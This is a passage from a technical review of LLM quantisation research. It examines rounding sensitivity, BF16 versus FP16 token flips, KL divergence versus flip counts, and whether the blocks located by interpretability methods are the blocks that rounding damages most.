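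Compression methods use this freedom deliberately. *D²Quant* (Yan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second scale for each column of the down matrix and folds it into the up matrix afterwards. With Qwen3-8B at 2 bits, this raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 53.94% to 57.21%. A simpler version, which rescaled the channels once before rounding, reduced accuracy to 52.28%. Rescaling therefore helps only if it suits the rounding, but both results support the objection equally, because both show that rescaling changes the effect of rounding.

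Rotations use the same freedom more broadly. Multiplying a row of four weights such as (3.0, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1) by a Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries here are all ½ or −½, gives (1.6, 1.3, 1.6, 1.5). The largest weight falls by almost half, and so does the scale. Rotating the inputs to match keeps the function the same. For the residual stream, this means rotating the embedding, everything the blocks write, every matrix that reads the stream, and the unembedding. This works with RMSNorm once its learned factors are moved into the matrices after it, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Each block's output rotates together with the unembedding vectors, so their dot products, and therefore all direct contributions, are unchanged.

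Jokar classifies 43 methods that transform weights or activations before rounding without changing the function the model computes. One of these, smoothing, divides large activations by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by it, which makes the activations easier to round and the weights harder. Gadhikar and colleagues searched for the rotation that minimises the fourth powers of the weights, which penalises outliers. Their rotations beat earlier ones when only the weights were rounded but did worse when the activations were also rounded to 4 bits, so the choice of coordinates that minimises sensitivity depends on the kind of rounding.

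The objection applies only to the error in the second-order formula. When the formula is written for an error in a block's output, as in *FIMA-Q*, rescaling channels inside the block changes the error that rounding produces but leaves the Fisher matrix unchanged. Adding noise of a fixed relative size to what each block writes would therefore give a map that no rescaling inside the blocks could alter. The toy model's 20% shrinkage is a test of this kind.

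Training might store important computations in the weights in a characteristic way, but this is an empirical claim about trained models that a sensitivity map alone can't establish. A sensitivity peak that remains after several function-preserving transformations would be much better evidence than one measured in a single set of coordinates.

### Training choices

Ordinary training choices also affect sensitivity to rounding. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues tested the then common view that large models inevitably develop extreme activations that make them hard to quantise. They trained 6-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, varied one setting at a time, and rounded weights and activations to 8 bits.

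Models trained with more weight decay, which penalises large weights, were less sensitive to rounding. With a weight decay of 0.1, rounding reduced average performance on eight tasks by 0.09%, compared with 1.36% at 0.001. More dropout made the models more sensitive, and limiting the size of gradient steps made them less so. The 16-bit format used in training also affected sensitivity. At a weight decay of 0.01, rounding reduced performance by 1.73% in a model trained with fp16, but slightly improved it in a model trained with bf16, which covers a wider range of values.

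Apart from the model with the heaviest dropout, these models performed similarly before rounding, so the differences don't simply reflect model quality. They are small, though, and with only 17 models in total, few runs can have been repeated. The models also don't compute identical functions, so this is weaker evidence than the rescaling argument. It does show that a difference in sensitivity between two model families may partly reflect their training settings. The experiments covered whole models, so they don't show whether such settings also change which blocks are most sensitive.

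### When rounding breaks the computation

The second-order formula assumes that a rounded block still does roughly what it did before. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested when this is true in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*. They quantised whole models with GPTQ, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, gave them factual prompts such as "The capital of [X] is", and compared their internal vectors with those of the full-precision models. The table covers facts that the full-precision model answered correctly and the 4-bit model got wrong.

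| | 4-bit model | 2-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in the logit lens | Emerges in the middle to late layers, but weakly | Never emerges |
| Restoring the original vector at the subject's last token, in early layers | Recovers much of the answer's probability | Has almost no effect |
| MLP gate inputs with the wrong sign | Few | More than 30% |
| Cosine between MLP output and the original | About 0.8 | Near 0 |
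| Overlap of the error's main directions with the original signal's | About 0.3 | About 0.8 |

At 4 bits, the model performs the same computation with added noise, even on questions where the noise changes the answer. At 2 bits, it no longer performs that computation. Zhou and colleagues kept the early layers at higher precision so that the 2-bit layers received good inputs, but the vectors still stopped resembling the originals as soon as they entered the 2-bit layers.

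Repairs also worked differently on the 4-bit and 2-bit models. Keeping the first two layers of the 4-bit Llama at 8 bits recovered 68% of the facts it had lost. This figure may overstate the benefit, because the test set contained only the 4-bit model's failures, so the score could only improve. Neither similar protection nor a more advanced correction method repaired the 2-bit model.

Rounding a single block too coarsely can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues rounded only layer 0 of Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits and left the other 31 layers at full precision. Accuracy fell from 100% to 65% on facts that the 4-bit model also answered correctly, and to 15% on facts that the 4-bit model got wrong. When layers 0 to 5 were at 2 bits, accuracy was below 3% on both sets.

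At 4 bits, a sensitivity score usually reflects how strongly the output responds to noise in a working block. Rounding to 2 bits is closer to deleting the block, and it can do more harm because a deleted block adds nothing, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that 2-bit errors lie mostly in the directions that the model uses for its own signals. Salfati's 2-bit peak at block 0 of GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence of how much precision that block's weights need.

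The number of bits doesn't determine which case applies. Zhou and colleagues stress that their two kinds of failure aren't tied to specific bit widths, and the 2-bit Qwen3-8B of Yan and colleagues still averaged 57% on tasks where the original scored 68%. A researcher who quantises a block to 2 bits can check which case applies by comparing the block's output with that of the original block on the same inputs. The researcher can also follow the method of Lu and Ni and add only half of the rounding error to the block's weights. If the KL divergence falls to about a quarter of its value at full error, the error is small enough for the second-order formula. If it falls by much more or much less, the score at full error doesn't measure the block's response to small changes.

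## Small rounding errors and close decisions at the output

Switching a model from one 16-bit number format to another introduces much smaller errors than 4-bit or 8-bit rounding, but they can still change its output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed the precision and read out intermediate predictions on the same prompts, then tried to trace each changed token to a part of the model. Their results show how easily one can mistake the place where an error changes the choice of token for the place where the model computed the candidates.

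### Two 16-bit formats

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists FP16 with 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, and BF16 with 8 and 7. BF16's extra exponent bits give it the same range as a 32-bit number, whereas FP16 stops at 65,504. However, BF16's rounding errors are about eight times as large. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart and neighbouring FP16 numbers are 0.0156 apart. Logits of 20.05 and 20.02 therefore both become 20 in BF16 but remain distinct in FP16.

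Du and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. They ran six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in both formats, and between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed somewhere. Repeated runs in the same format were identical, so random variation did not cause the differences. A single changed token can alter the rest of the output, because the model then continues from a different text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) had already linked such changes to small gaps between the top two tokens.

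A change in the text doesn't always change the result. On a set of programming problems, 74% of Qwen2.5-3B's programs differed between the formats, but on 97.6% of the problems the two versions either both passed the tests or both failed.

### When a token flips

Let $z(v)$ be the original logit of token $v$, $\Delta z(v)$ the change in it, and $v_1$ the original top token. Ignoring exact ties, the top token changes if and only if some rival $v$ satisfies

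$$\Delta z(v) - \Delta z(v_1) > z(v_1) - z(v).$$

The rival's gain relative to the leader must exceed the original gap. This is only a rearrangement of the statement that the rival ends up ahead, but it shows why the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect:

| | Original logit | After a small error | After a large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 12.40 | 12.42 | 12.90 |
| Paris | 12.30 | 12.45 | 12.85 |
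| Milan | 9.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

The small error changes the predicted token from "Rome" to "Paris", because "Paris" gains 0.13 on "Rome" and the gap was 0.10. The large error raises "Paris" by 0.55, but it also raises "Rome" by 0.50, so "Rome" stays ahead. "Milan" gains 0.50 on "Rome" but needs 3.40 to overtake it.

The margin is the difference between the logits of the top two tokens. Direct logit attribution splits it into contributions from each block. A margin of 0.10 might be the sum of +6.0 from one block and −5.9 from the others combined. An error of −0.2 in any of these terms changes the predicted token, so the block where the error arises may not be the one that contributed +6.0.

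### Similar errors, different margins

Du and colleagues did most of their tracing on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, using 100 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The two formats gave different outputs on 59 problems and the same output on the other 41. The team examined the step where the outputs first diverged in each differing pair, and a matched random step in each identical pair.

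| Average | Outputs diverged | Outputs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two residual vectors after the last block | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Distance between the two sets of logits | 4.93 | 5.56 |
| Margin | 0.04 | 5.73 |

The error was slightly smaller where the outputs diverged than where they matched. Its average size along the direction separating the two leading tokens was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.025 in one and 0.026 in the other. The pattern was the same in Qwen2.5-3B.

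The difference in margins between flipped and random steps is almost inevitable. Du and colleagues estimate that the format typically changes the difference between two logits by about 0.04, so a flip can hardly happen when the margin is much larger than that, as it usually is at a random step. The finding that flips don't require an unusually large error is more informative. The error still matters, because when two steps have the same small margin, only the error can explain why one flips and the other doesn't. Comparing flips with close decisions that didn't flip would have tested the error's role better.

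### Inserting the FP16 vector

Du and colleagues used activation patching to find which part of TinyLlama causes the flips. They ran the model in BF16, replaced the residual vector at one depth with the vector from the FP16 run, and let the rest of the model continue in BF16. They could do this for 34 of the 59 flips. The other 25 disappeared when the model processed the whole text from scratch, which suggests that they depended on rounding errors in the keys and values that attention had stored from earlier tokens.

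| FP16 vector inserted after | Flips that changed to FP16's token |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 29% |
| Blocks 0 to 20, on average | about 36% |
| Block 21, the last | 65% |
| Final normalisation | 71% |

Du and colleagues conclude that causal responsibility is concentrated at the end of the model. That is reasonable for the rounding errors, since many blocks can still add new errors after an early insertion. But this concentration is not evidence of where the model computed the two candidate tokens, because the vector inserted after block 21 contains the contributions of all 22 blocks.

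The last row also fits poorly with their claim that the unembedding causes about 98% of the error in the logits. This insertion changes only the input to the unembedding, which still runs in BF16. If the unembedding caused nearly all the error, the output should usually have remained the BF16 token, but it did so in only 7 of the 34 cases. The 98% comes from a rough formula with several simplifying assumptions, and a related formula underestimated the measured gap between the final residual vectors by a factor of 2.6. The insertion experiment is better evidence, despite its small sample.

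### Reading the decision before the last block

The team then applied the logit lens to both runs. The table shows, at each depth, how often the two formats had the same top token and how often the BF16 run's top token already matched its final prediction.

| Readout after | Same top token in both formats (diverged) | Final token already on top (diverged) | Final token already on top (agreed) |
|---|---|---|---|
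| Block 10 | 98% | 2% | 17% |
| Block 15 | 95% | 7% | 49% |
| Block 18 | 93% | 34% | 76% |
| Block 20 | 97% | 39% | 90% |
| Block 21 | 76% | 100% | 100% |

When outputs agreed, the final token usually ranked first well before the last block, but when they diverged, it ranked first after block 20 in only 39% of cases. Late decisions therefore tend to be close, although the comparison with random steps exaggerates the difference because many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict.

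Du and colleagues interpret the drop from 97% to 76% as a reversal produced by the unembedding. But the logit lens applies the unembedding at every depth, so the unembedding alone can't explain a difference between the last two rows. Block 21 lies between those rows, and in 61% of the diverged cases it also changed the top token, so it was still substantially affecting the prediction.

### Repairing the unembedding

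The most practical experiment recomputed the unembedding in FP32, a 32-bit format, whenever the margin fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems on which TinyLlama's BF16 and FP16 outputs were then identical.

| Computed in FP32 | Identical outputs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Unembedding, at close decisions | 63% |
| Unembedding, at every step | 60% |
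| Unembedding and final normalisation | 44% |
| Whole model, with weights stored in BF16 or FP16 | 88% |
| Whole model, with weights also stored in FP32 | 100% |

Recomputing only the two largest logits worked as well as recomputing all 32,000, as one would expect if the third-largest logit is rarely close enough to the largest to change the prediction.

The 88% result shows that rounding inside the blocks matters, despite the fall from 63% to 44%. Du and colleagues attribute the fall to partial recomputation creating new trajectories, which can diverge at steps that were previously safe. More precision helps reliably only when it covers the whole computation. The remaining 12% comes from the weights, which differ slightly because BF16 and FP16 round the same checkpoint differently.

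Unless they are very small, two unequal BF16 logits differ by at least 0.001, so with a threshold of 0.001 the repair acts almost entirely on exact ties in the BF16 run. The counts fit this, since the margin was exactly zero in 30 of the 59 diverged outputs, and the repair acted on 30 and fixed 22. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from separating logits that BF16 had rounded to the same value.

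The gain ranged from 36 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B to none for a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was 3 points on one type of GPU and 20 on another. Changing the hardware doesn't change where a model computes its answer, so a successful repair at the unembedding doesn't show where that computation happens.

Two experiments with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, show this more clearly. When only TinyLlama's unembedding ran in FP8, 30% of outputs matched the BF16 ones. Recomputing the close decisions, now with a threshold of 0.25, raised this to 100%. When all the model's linear layers ran in FP8, only 10% matched, and the same recomputation added one percentage point. The blocks had the same function in both experiments, but in the second they also introduced errors that the unembedding could not remove.

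Rounding in the unembedding, the model's last step, can change which of two close candidates ranks first. But the unembedding only compares the final residual vector with a fixed vector for each token, so whatever made "Rome" and "Paris" the leading candidates for this prompt was already in the residual stream.

### Fitting the last block to the logits

Many compression methods choose each block's rounded weights to keep its output close to the original in squared error. *LFQ* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for every block except the last, which it fits to the original model's token probabilities. This exception could also be misread as evidence that the computation happens at the end of the model.

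Their example uses a final vector with two entries and a vocabulary of two tokens to show why this helps. The original vector is (0.8, 0.2), and the rounded block gives (0.7, 0.3). With unembedding vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 1.0), the logits change from 0.50 and 0.44 to 0.50 and 0.51. The error in the vector is small, but its direction raises the second token's logit above the first's. A method that ignores the unembedding treats this error like any other of the same size.

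With 4-bit weights in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, LFQ raised the average score on instruction-following and mathematics from 75.8 to 76.9, using the best of three underlying methods. The original model scored 79.7. In a reasoning model, LFQ raised the number of competition problems solved from 9 to 13 out of 30; the original solved 14.

Fitting more blocks to the probabilities added little. With the last two blocks fitted this way, the Llama score was 77.1. Lee and colleagues lost most of the gain, scoring 76.2, when they fitted only the second-to-last block to the probabilities and then fitted the last block to its own output. They conclude that the choice of block to fit to the logits matters far more than the number of blocks.

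This is good advice for compression, but it doesn't show that the computation happens in the last block. The last block's output goes straight to the normalisation and the unembedding, so no later block can disturb a correction made there, and the correction can also offset errors from earlier blocks. Fitting the last block to its own output afterwards introduces new errors, because that fit takes no account of which token is ahead. All this would be true even if the last block contributed almost nothing to the original prediction. LFQ changes how one chooses the rounded weights, and its gain measures how useful that choice is at the end of the model.

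### Counting flips and averaging KL divergence

Lee and colleagues also argue that cross-entropy, the quantity they minimise, protects the top token better than squared error does. They compare two cases. In the first, rounding changes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, which flips the top token. In the second, it changes 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, which doesn't. The squared error is lower in the first case (0.08 against 0.18), while the cross-entropy is lower in the second (0.55 against 0.75). But cross-entropy includes the uncertainty of the original prediction, which rounding can't change. Subtracting it leaves the KL divergence, which, like squared error, is lower in the case where the token flips (0.08 against 0.23).

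The same thing can happen when one ranks blocks. Suppose a text has 100 positions, with two possible tokens at each. Rounding block A slightly changes ten close decisions, while rounding block B greatly changes one confident decision:

| | Positions changed | Logit difference there | Flips | Average KL divergence | Average total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0.1 → −0.1 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 |
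| Block B | 1 | 3.0 → 0.5 | 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 |

Block B is six times as sensitive as block A by KL divergence, but only quantising block A changes any tokens. Ranking the blocks by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, puts block A first, as does counting the changed tokens.

Felicio (2026) explains the difference in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. A small error changes the margin, and therefore the number of flips, roughly in proportion to its size, while the KL divergence grows with the square of the error. Squaring also gives extra weight to the few positions with the largest changes, and averaging over the text hides how unevenly the damage is spread.

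Such reversals seem to be rare. Felicio compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models, using pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. Within one model and text, KL divergence put only 0.2% of the pairs in the wrong order. Across different models and texts, it put 10.8% in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation. A sensitivity map normally uses one model and one text, so its ranking should usually stay the same if flips replace KL divergence. However, only 52 of the 802 copies had a single layer rounded, so this is weaker evidence for per-block maps than for comparisons of whole models. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) also found that KL divergence correlates well with flips, which it defines as answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

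How one computes the two measures also matters. To stop one flip from causing others, *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* has the original model write a response, then compares the original and quantised models' top tokens at each position of that fixed text. For Qwen3-8B at an average of 5.7 bits per weight, 98.2% of the top tokens matched in the median response. Exact ties are another problem, and Felicio found that they typically occur at about 1% of greedy steps when the logits are in BF16. KL divergence has its own numerical errors. When *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* ranked 28 layers, computing the divergence in FP16 put 19 of the 378 pairs in the wrong order, and BF16 versions misordered up to 158. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) points out that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary also counts changes among tokens that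 the model would never produce.

For a single prediction, the change in the margin is more useful than a flip count or KL divergence. It has a size and a sign, and it is in the same units as the block's direct contribution. A flip count doesn't register a margin that falls from 3.0 to 0.1, and KL divergence doesn't show whether rounding helped or hurt the leading token.

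## Tests of whether sensitive blocks are the blocks that compute

If a few blocks do most of the computation behind a prediction, rounding those blocks should damage the prediction most. Researchers can test this by using one method to measure each block's contribution to the prediction and another to measure the damage from rounding it, then comparing the results in the same model. If the results agree, a measure of contribution that takes little compute could help with compression by replacing the many runs needed to round or restore every block in turn.

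### Nine models and 22 tasks

In *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, Hu and Ramachandran ran the broadest test of this kind. They scored nine Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OpenLLaMA models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 22 tasks including reading comprehension, factual recall and symbolic puzzles. Rounding all the weights to 4 bits lowered the average score. They then returned one block at a time to 8 bits, which was almost lossless in these models, and measured what share of the lost score this recovered. They also checked whether head activity, activation patching or weight statistics could have predicted the results.

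To measure head activity, they recorded how active each attention head was on a task compared with its average over all tasks. This profile stands in for the task's circuit, meaning the set of components the model uses for it. Drift is one minus the cosine between a task's profile before and after rounding. Across the 198 pairs of model and task, tasks with more drift lost more accuracy, but the correlation almost vanished once Hu and Ramachandran controlled for the model and the type of task:

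| Held constant | Correlation between drift and lost accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 | 0.25 to 0.49 |
| Type of task | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |
| Model | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Model and type of task | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.20 |

Some models and task types evidently have both more drift and more damage, which produces a correlation even if drift doesn't cause the damage. The controlled result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. It also compares tasks rather than blocks, so even a strong correlation would have shown only which tasks suffer from rounding, not which blocks to restore.

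Activation patching gives a more direct comparison. It traced the computation to the MLPs of the first and last blocks, so Hu and Ramachandran restored those two blocks together. In the table, the "even share" is what two blocks would recover if every block contributed equally.

| Model | First and last blocks | Even share for two blocks | Best single block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 6% | 50.9% (block 31) |
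| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.6% | 7% | 14.9% (block 2) |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 16.3% | 8% | 9.2% (block 6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 6% | 39.7% (block 4) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.2% | 13% | 29.5% (block 1) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.8% | 7% | 4.7% (block 0) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 7% | 36.5% (block 1) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2% | 6% | 43.7% (block 1) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.1% | 8% | 3.9% (block 2) |

The pair recovered 13% or less in six of the nine models, and Hu and Ramachandran conclude that the site of computation does not predict the best site for repair. The result looks more mixed when compared with even shares, since the pair recovered at least twice its even share in four models and less than its even share in four others. The best block was among the first seven in every model except Mistral. Patching therefore often identified roughly the right region, but not precisely enough to choose a block. In Llama-3-8B,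 block 1 alone recovered 44% of the loss, while blocks 0 and 31 together recovered 2%.

Weight statistics did no better. The spread of the weights correctly identified block 1 in all three Llama 3 models, but restoring the blocks it picked in Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B recovered nothing. Rounding error also failed to identify the sensitive blocks in Qwen3-8B. The three blocks whose restoration helped most contain about 7% of the model's total weight error, slightly less than the 8% they would contain if the error were spread evenly across all 36 blocks. This fits Dewage and colleagues' finding that weight error explains little of the variation between layers.

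### How concentrated the damage is

Hu and Ramachandran also restored blocks cumulatively, starting with those that had recovered the most on their own. On average, it took 20% of the blocks to recover half the lost score, 49% to recover three-quarters, and 73% to recover nine-tenths. They call the damage diffuse, which is fair if the goal is to repair the whole model. But recovering half the loss with a fifth of the blocks shows considerable concentration, since it would take half the blocks if all contributed equally. The curve somewhat overstates this concentration because the same questions were used to rank the blocks and to score the result.

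Qwen3-8B is the clear exception. Restoring block 4 recovered 40% of its loss, adding block 2 raised this to 88%, and adding block 6 raised it to 102% (the excess over 100% is sampling noise). Block 4 was the best single block, so blocks 2 and 4 restored separately would recover at most 80% in total, less than the 88% they recovered together. None of the predictors had identified these blocks.

A further experiment suggests that the rounding format caused much of the damage. Hu and Ramachandran had given each row of a matrix a single scale, a deliberately coarse method that does a lot of harm. Giving every group of 128 weights its own scale adds 0.146 bits per weight. In the eight models whose dimensions allow it, this recovered between 33% and 79% of the lost score. Giving the same number of extra bits to the best blocks recovered between 3% and 55%. Finer scales recovered more in every model,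 by at least 21 percentage points.

This is useful advice for compression, but it is also a reason to doubt that sensitivity locates computation, because most of the mapped damage in six of the eight models disappears with the group size that engineers commonly use. Hu and Ramachandran did not test whether the same blocks would stand out in the remaining damage. They also note that they restored only whole blocks, tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and did not try second-derivative measures of sensitivity. Recoveries in the smallest models were close to the noise.

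### Late readouts and accumulated errors

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found a similar mismatch using the logit lens. They rounded four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits and measured the increase in loss on 10,000 web documents. Different rounding methods raised the loss on much the same documents, with an average correlation of 0.82 over 50 pairs of methods. They then compared the worst-affected tenth of the documents with a control group from the less affected half.

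In Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, restoring the late layers to 16 bits repaired little of the damage from 3-bit quantisation. Logit-lens readouts from the original model had a higher loss on the worst-affected documents than on the control group until about layer 36, where the loss began to fall sharply. On the same documents, readouts from the 3-bit model stayed close to the original's until layer 33. These results could mean that the documents need precise weights in the last few layers, so Chang and colleagues returned every layer above 32 (18% of the layers) to 16 bits. Perplexity on the worst-affected documents fell only from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 in the original model.

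They conclude that imprecise late weights are not the main cause. When perplexity is converted to loss, restoring the late layers recovered about 17% of the damage, almost exactly the share of layers restored. The late layers therefore appear to matter about as much as an average layer, rather than less. Restoring the same number of early layers would have made this much clearer.

Their explanation is that errors accumulate on the way to the late layers, and that they grow faster on some documents because of the normalisation before each MLP. Residual vectors often contain a few very large entries, and the normalisation's learned factors shrink many of them. Suppose the factor for the first of four entries is 0.1 and the others are 1:

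| | With a large outlier | With a small outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector | (20, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 1, 1) |
| Length | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Root mean square | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| After normalisation | (0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | (0.15, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76) |
| Length after normalisation | 0.26 | 1.32 |

The vector that was shorter becomes the longer of the two. Its larger entries multiply the rounding errors in the MLP's weights, so the MLP adds a larger error to the residual stream, and this repeats across blocks. The measurements fit this account. The length of the original model's final residual vector correlated at −0.66 to −0.80 with the increase in loss after quantisation, averaged over the 3-bit methods for each model. In most upper layers, longer MLP inputs also went with larger errors in the MLP's output.

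Chang and colleagues then ran the 3-bit Mistral-Nemo on the worst-affected documents and replaced some of its activations in the upper half of the layers with those of the original model:

| Activations replaced | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 8.67 |
| Attention outputs | 7.61 |
| Outputs of the up matrices | 12.49 |
| Outputs of the gates | 6.13 |
| Whole MLP outputs | 6.05 |
| Original model | 5.60 |

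Correct gate outputs repair almost as much as correct MLP outputs. The gates fail mostly because earlier rounding has already damaged their inputs, rather than because their own weights are rounded. In a 3-bit Llama-3-8B, supplying the gates with correct inputs in the upper half of the layers lowered perplexity from 11.02 to 6.53, but restoring the gate weights to 16 bits lowered it only to 10.45.

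However, this comparison favours activations for another reason: a correct activation contains the results of every earlier block in the original model, and the patches supply such activations again at each upper layer. Restoring a weight matrix adds no such information. The experiment is good evidence that errors come from elsewhere in the model, but it doesn't identify the blocks that introduced most of them.

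### An older mismatch in fact editing

A similar problem appeared in 2023, in work on changing what a model outputs as fact. Researchers had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layers to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer predicts the answer. It then copies vectors from the undisturbed run into the noisy one and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

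In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing worked best where tracing found the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answered correctly, and used an editing method called ROME to replace each answer with a false one. At layer 6, the usual choice for this method, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

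These figures partly reflect how well the editing worked. On average, ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% presumably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. Still, because edits succeed at almost any layer, a successful edit is not good evidence of where a fact is located. The repairs at the unembedding, discussed in the previous section, raised the same problem.

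Hase and colleagues also tried a task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer despite the noise. Tracing then did predict success to some extent, though the choice of layer remained a far better predictor. How well a map matches an intervention therefore depends partly on whether both involve the same task.

### Probes and rounding damage

The most direct supporting evidence comes from a small experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a layer's vectors. One researcher trained probes on each of BERT-base's 12 layers to recover parts of speech, short phrases and named entities. Probes for parts of speech and phrases worked best at layer 4, and those for entities at layer 5. The researcher then rounded one layer at a time and measured how far each probe's accuracy fell at its best layer. Accuracy fell when that layer or the ones just before it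 were rounded, but rounding later layers had no effect.

The last part of this result is inevitable, because later layers can't change the vectors at an earlier one. The same applies to Qwen2.5-3B, where the best probes were at layers 4, 8 and 11. The researcher counted between 25 and 32 of its 36 layers as safe to round, which are the numbers of layers after layer 11 and after layer 4. The more informative finding is that the damage in BERT was concentrated near the best layer instead of being spread over all the earlier layers.

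The researcher also used the map to choose bit widths, giving 8 bits to the layers marked on it and 2 bits to the rest, for an average of 5 bits. The map came from one dataset, but it also helped on three new ones, where BERT kept 99–100% of its original accuracy. BERT kept 16–41% with 5 bits everywhere and 2–41% with the opposite layers protected. The experiment used only one random seed and narrow linguistic tasks, and the researcher doubts that the method would work for general-knowledge questions.

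### Protecting single weights

Better evidence that computation and rounding damage can coincide comes from Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, who selected individual weights instead of blocks. They kept about 0.35% of a model's weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest with GPTQ. To choose which weights to keep, they gave each weight $w$ a score that combines its size, its gradient on examples of the task, and the change that rounding makes to it:

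$$\text{score}(w) = |w|\cdot\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right|\cdot|\hat w - w|.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\hat w$ is the rounded weight. Multiplying the gradient by a small change in the weight approximates the resulting change in the loss. The gradient times the weight's size therefore estimates the effect of deleting the weight, which is a measure of its importance to the computation. The gradient times the rounding error estimates the damage from rounding it. Xiao and colleagues tried these measures separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%:

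| Weights chosen by | Accuracy at 2 bits | Accuracy at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| None kept | 26.8% | 56.3% |
| Size | 33.0% | 59.8% |
| Gradient | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × size | 47.9% | 63.3% |
| Gradient × rounding error | 47.8% | 63.2% |
| All three factors | 49.2% | 63.9% |
| Original model | 66.5% | 66.5% |

Estimated importance was as good as estimated rounding damage for choosing which weights to protect. Keeping a few weights in 1,000 at higher precision also recovered more than half of what the 2-bit model had lost. The two measures aren't independent, since both include the gradient, which accounts for most of the gain. But the result does show that a measure of importance that ignores rounding can be used to find weights worth protecting.

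Xiao and colleagues call the protected weights a circuit, which they define as a set of weights associated with performance on a task. They did not test whether the weights form a working mechanism, so the evidence does not fully support the term. The choice of examples strongly affected accuracy. At 2 bits, accuracy on humanities questions was 48.0% with humanities examples, 37.6% with science examples and 31.2% with Wikipedia text. But GPTQ also used these examples for calibration. At 3 bits, changing from Wikipedia to humanities examples raised accuracy by 9.5 points for plain GPTQ and by less than 4 points for the full method. Much of the benefit of matching the examples to the task may therefore come from better rounding by GPTQ.

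### Choosing layers for a task

Two other methods use a model's internal vectors to decide which whole layers need more bits. The task-aware method in *You Had One Job* runs the model on examples from one task and gives higher scores to layers whose vectors are varied in direction but low in variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were highest near the start and end of the model for trivia and programming, and high across the middle and late layers for mathematics. These scores are good evidence that tasks produce different patterns of activity, but they don't measure rounding damage.

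To compare the score with measured sensitivity, LeVi and colleagues also chose layers by rounding each one alone and recording the fall in task performance. They describe this second version as an upper bound. The table gives the share of trivia questions answered exactly right:

| | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.2% | 11.2% | 57.9% |
| Layers chosen by activity | 42.3% | 11.8% | 57.0% |
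| Layers chosen by measured sensitivity | 0.7% | 18.5% | 57.9% |
| AWQ | 2.3% | 9.2% | 53.4% |

On Phi-4-mini, accuracy collapsed with the sensitivity-based version, the supposed upper bound, while the score that takes less compute worked well. This is hard to explain if single-layer sensitivity reliably finds the layers a task needs. The sensitivity-based version also has identical results for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B on both measures of accuracy, which looks like a copying error.

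The success of the activity score is also weak evidence that it finds the right layers. By default, the method leaves the first and last two layers unrounded and keeps about 15% of the others at 16 bits and 45% at 8 bits. A 32-layer model would then average roughly 8 bits per weight, and at that precision most choices of layers should work well. Choosing the same number of layers at random would have been a useful control.

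Zeng, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *LSAQ*, came closer to using a running readout. They multiply the vectors entering and leaving a layer by the model's input embedding matrix and list the highest-scoring tokens for each. A layer counts as important if the two lists have few tokens in common:

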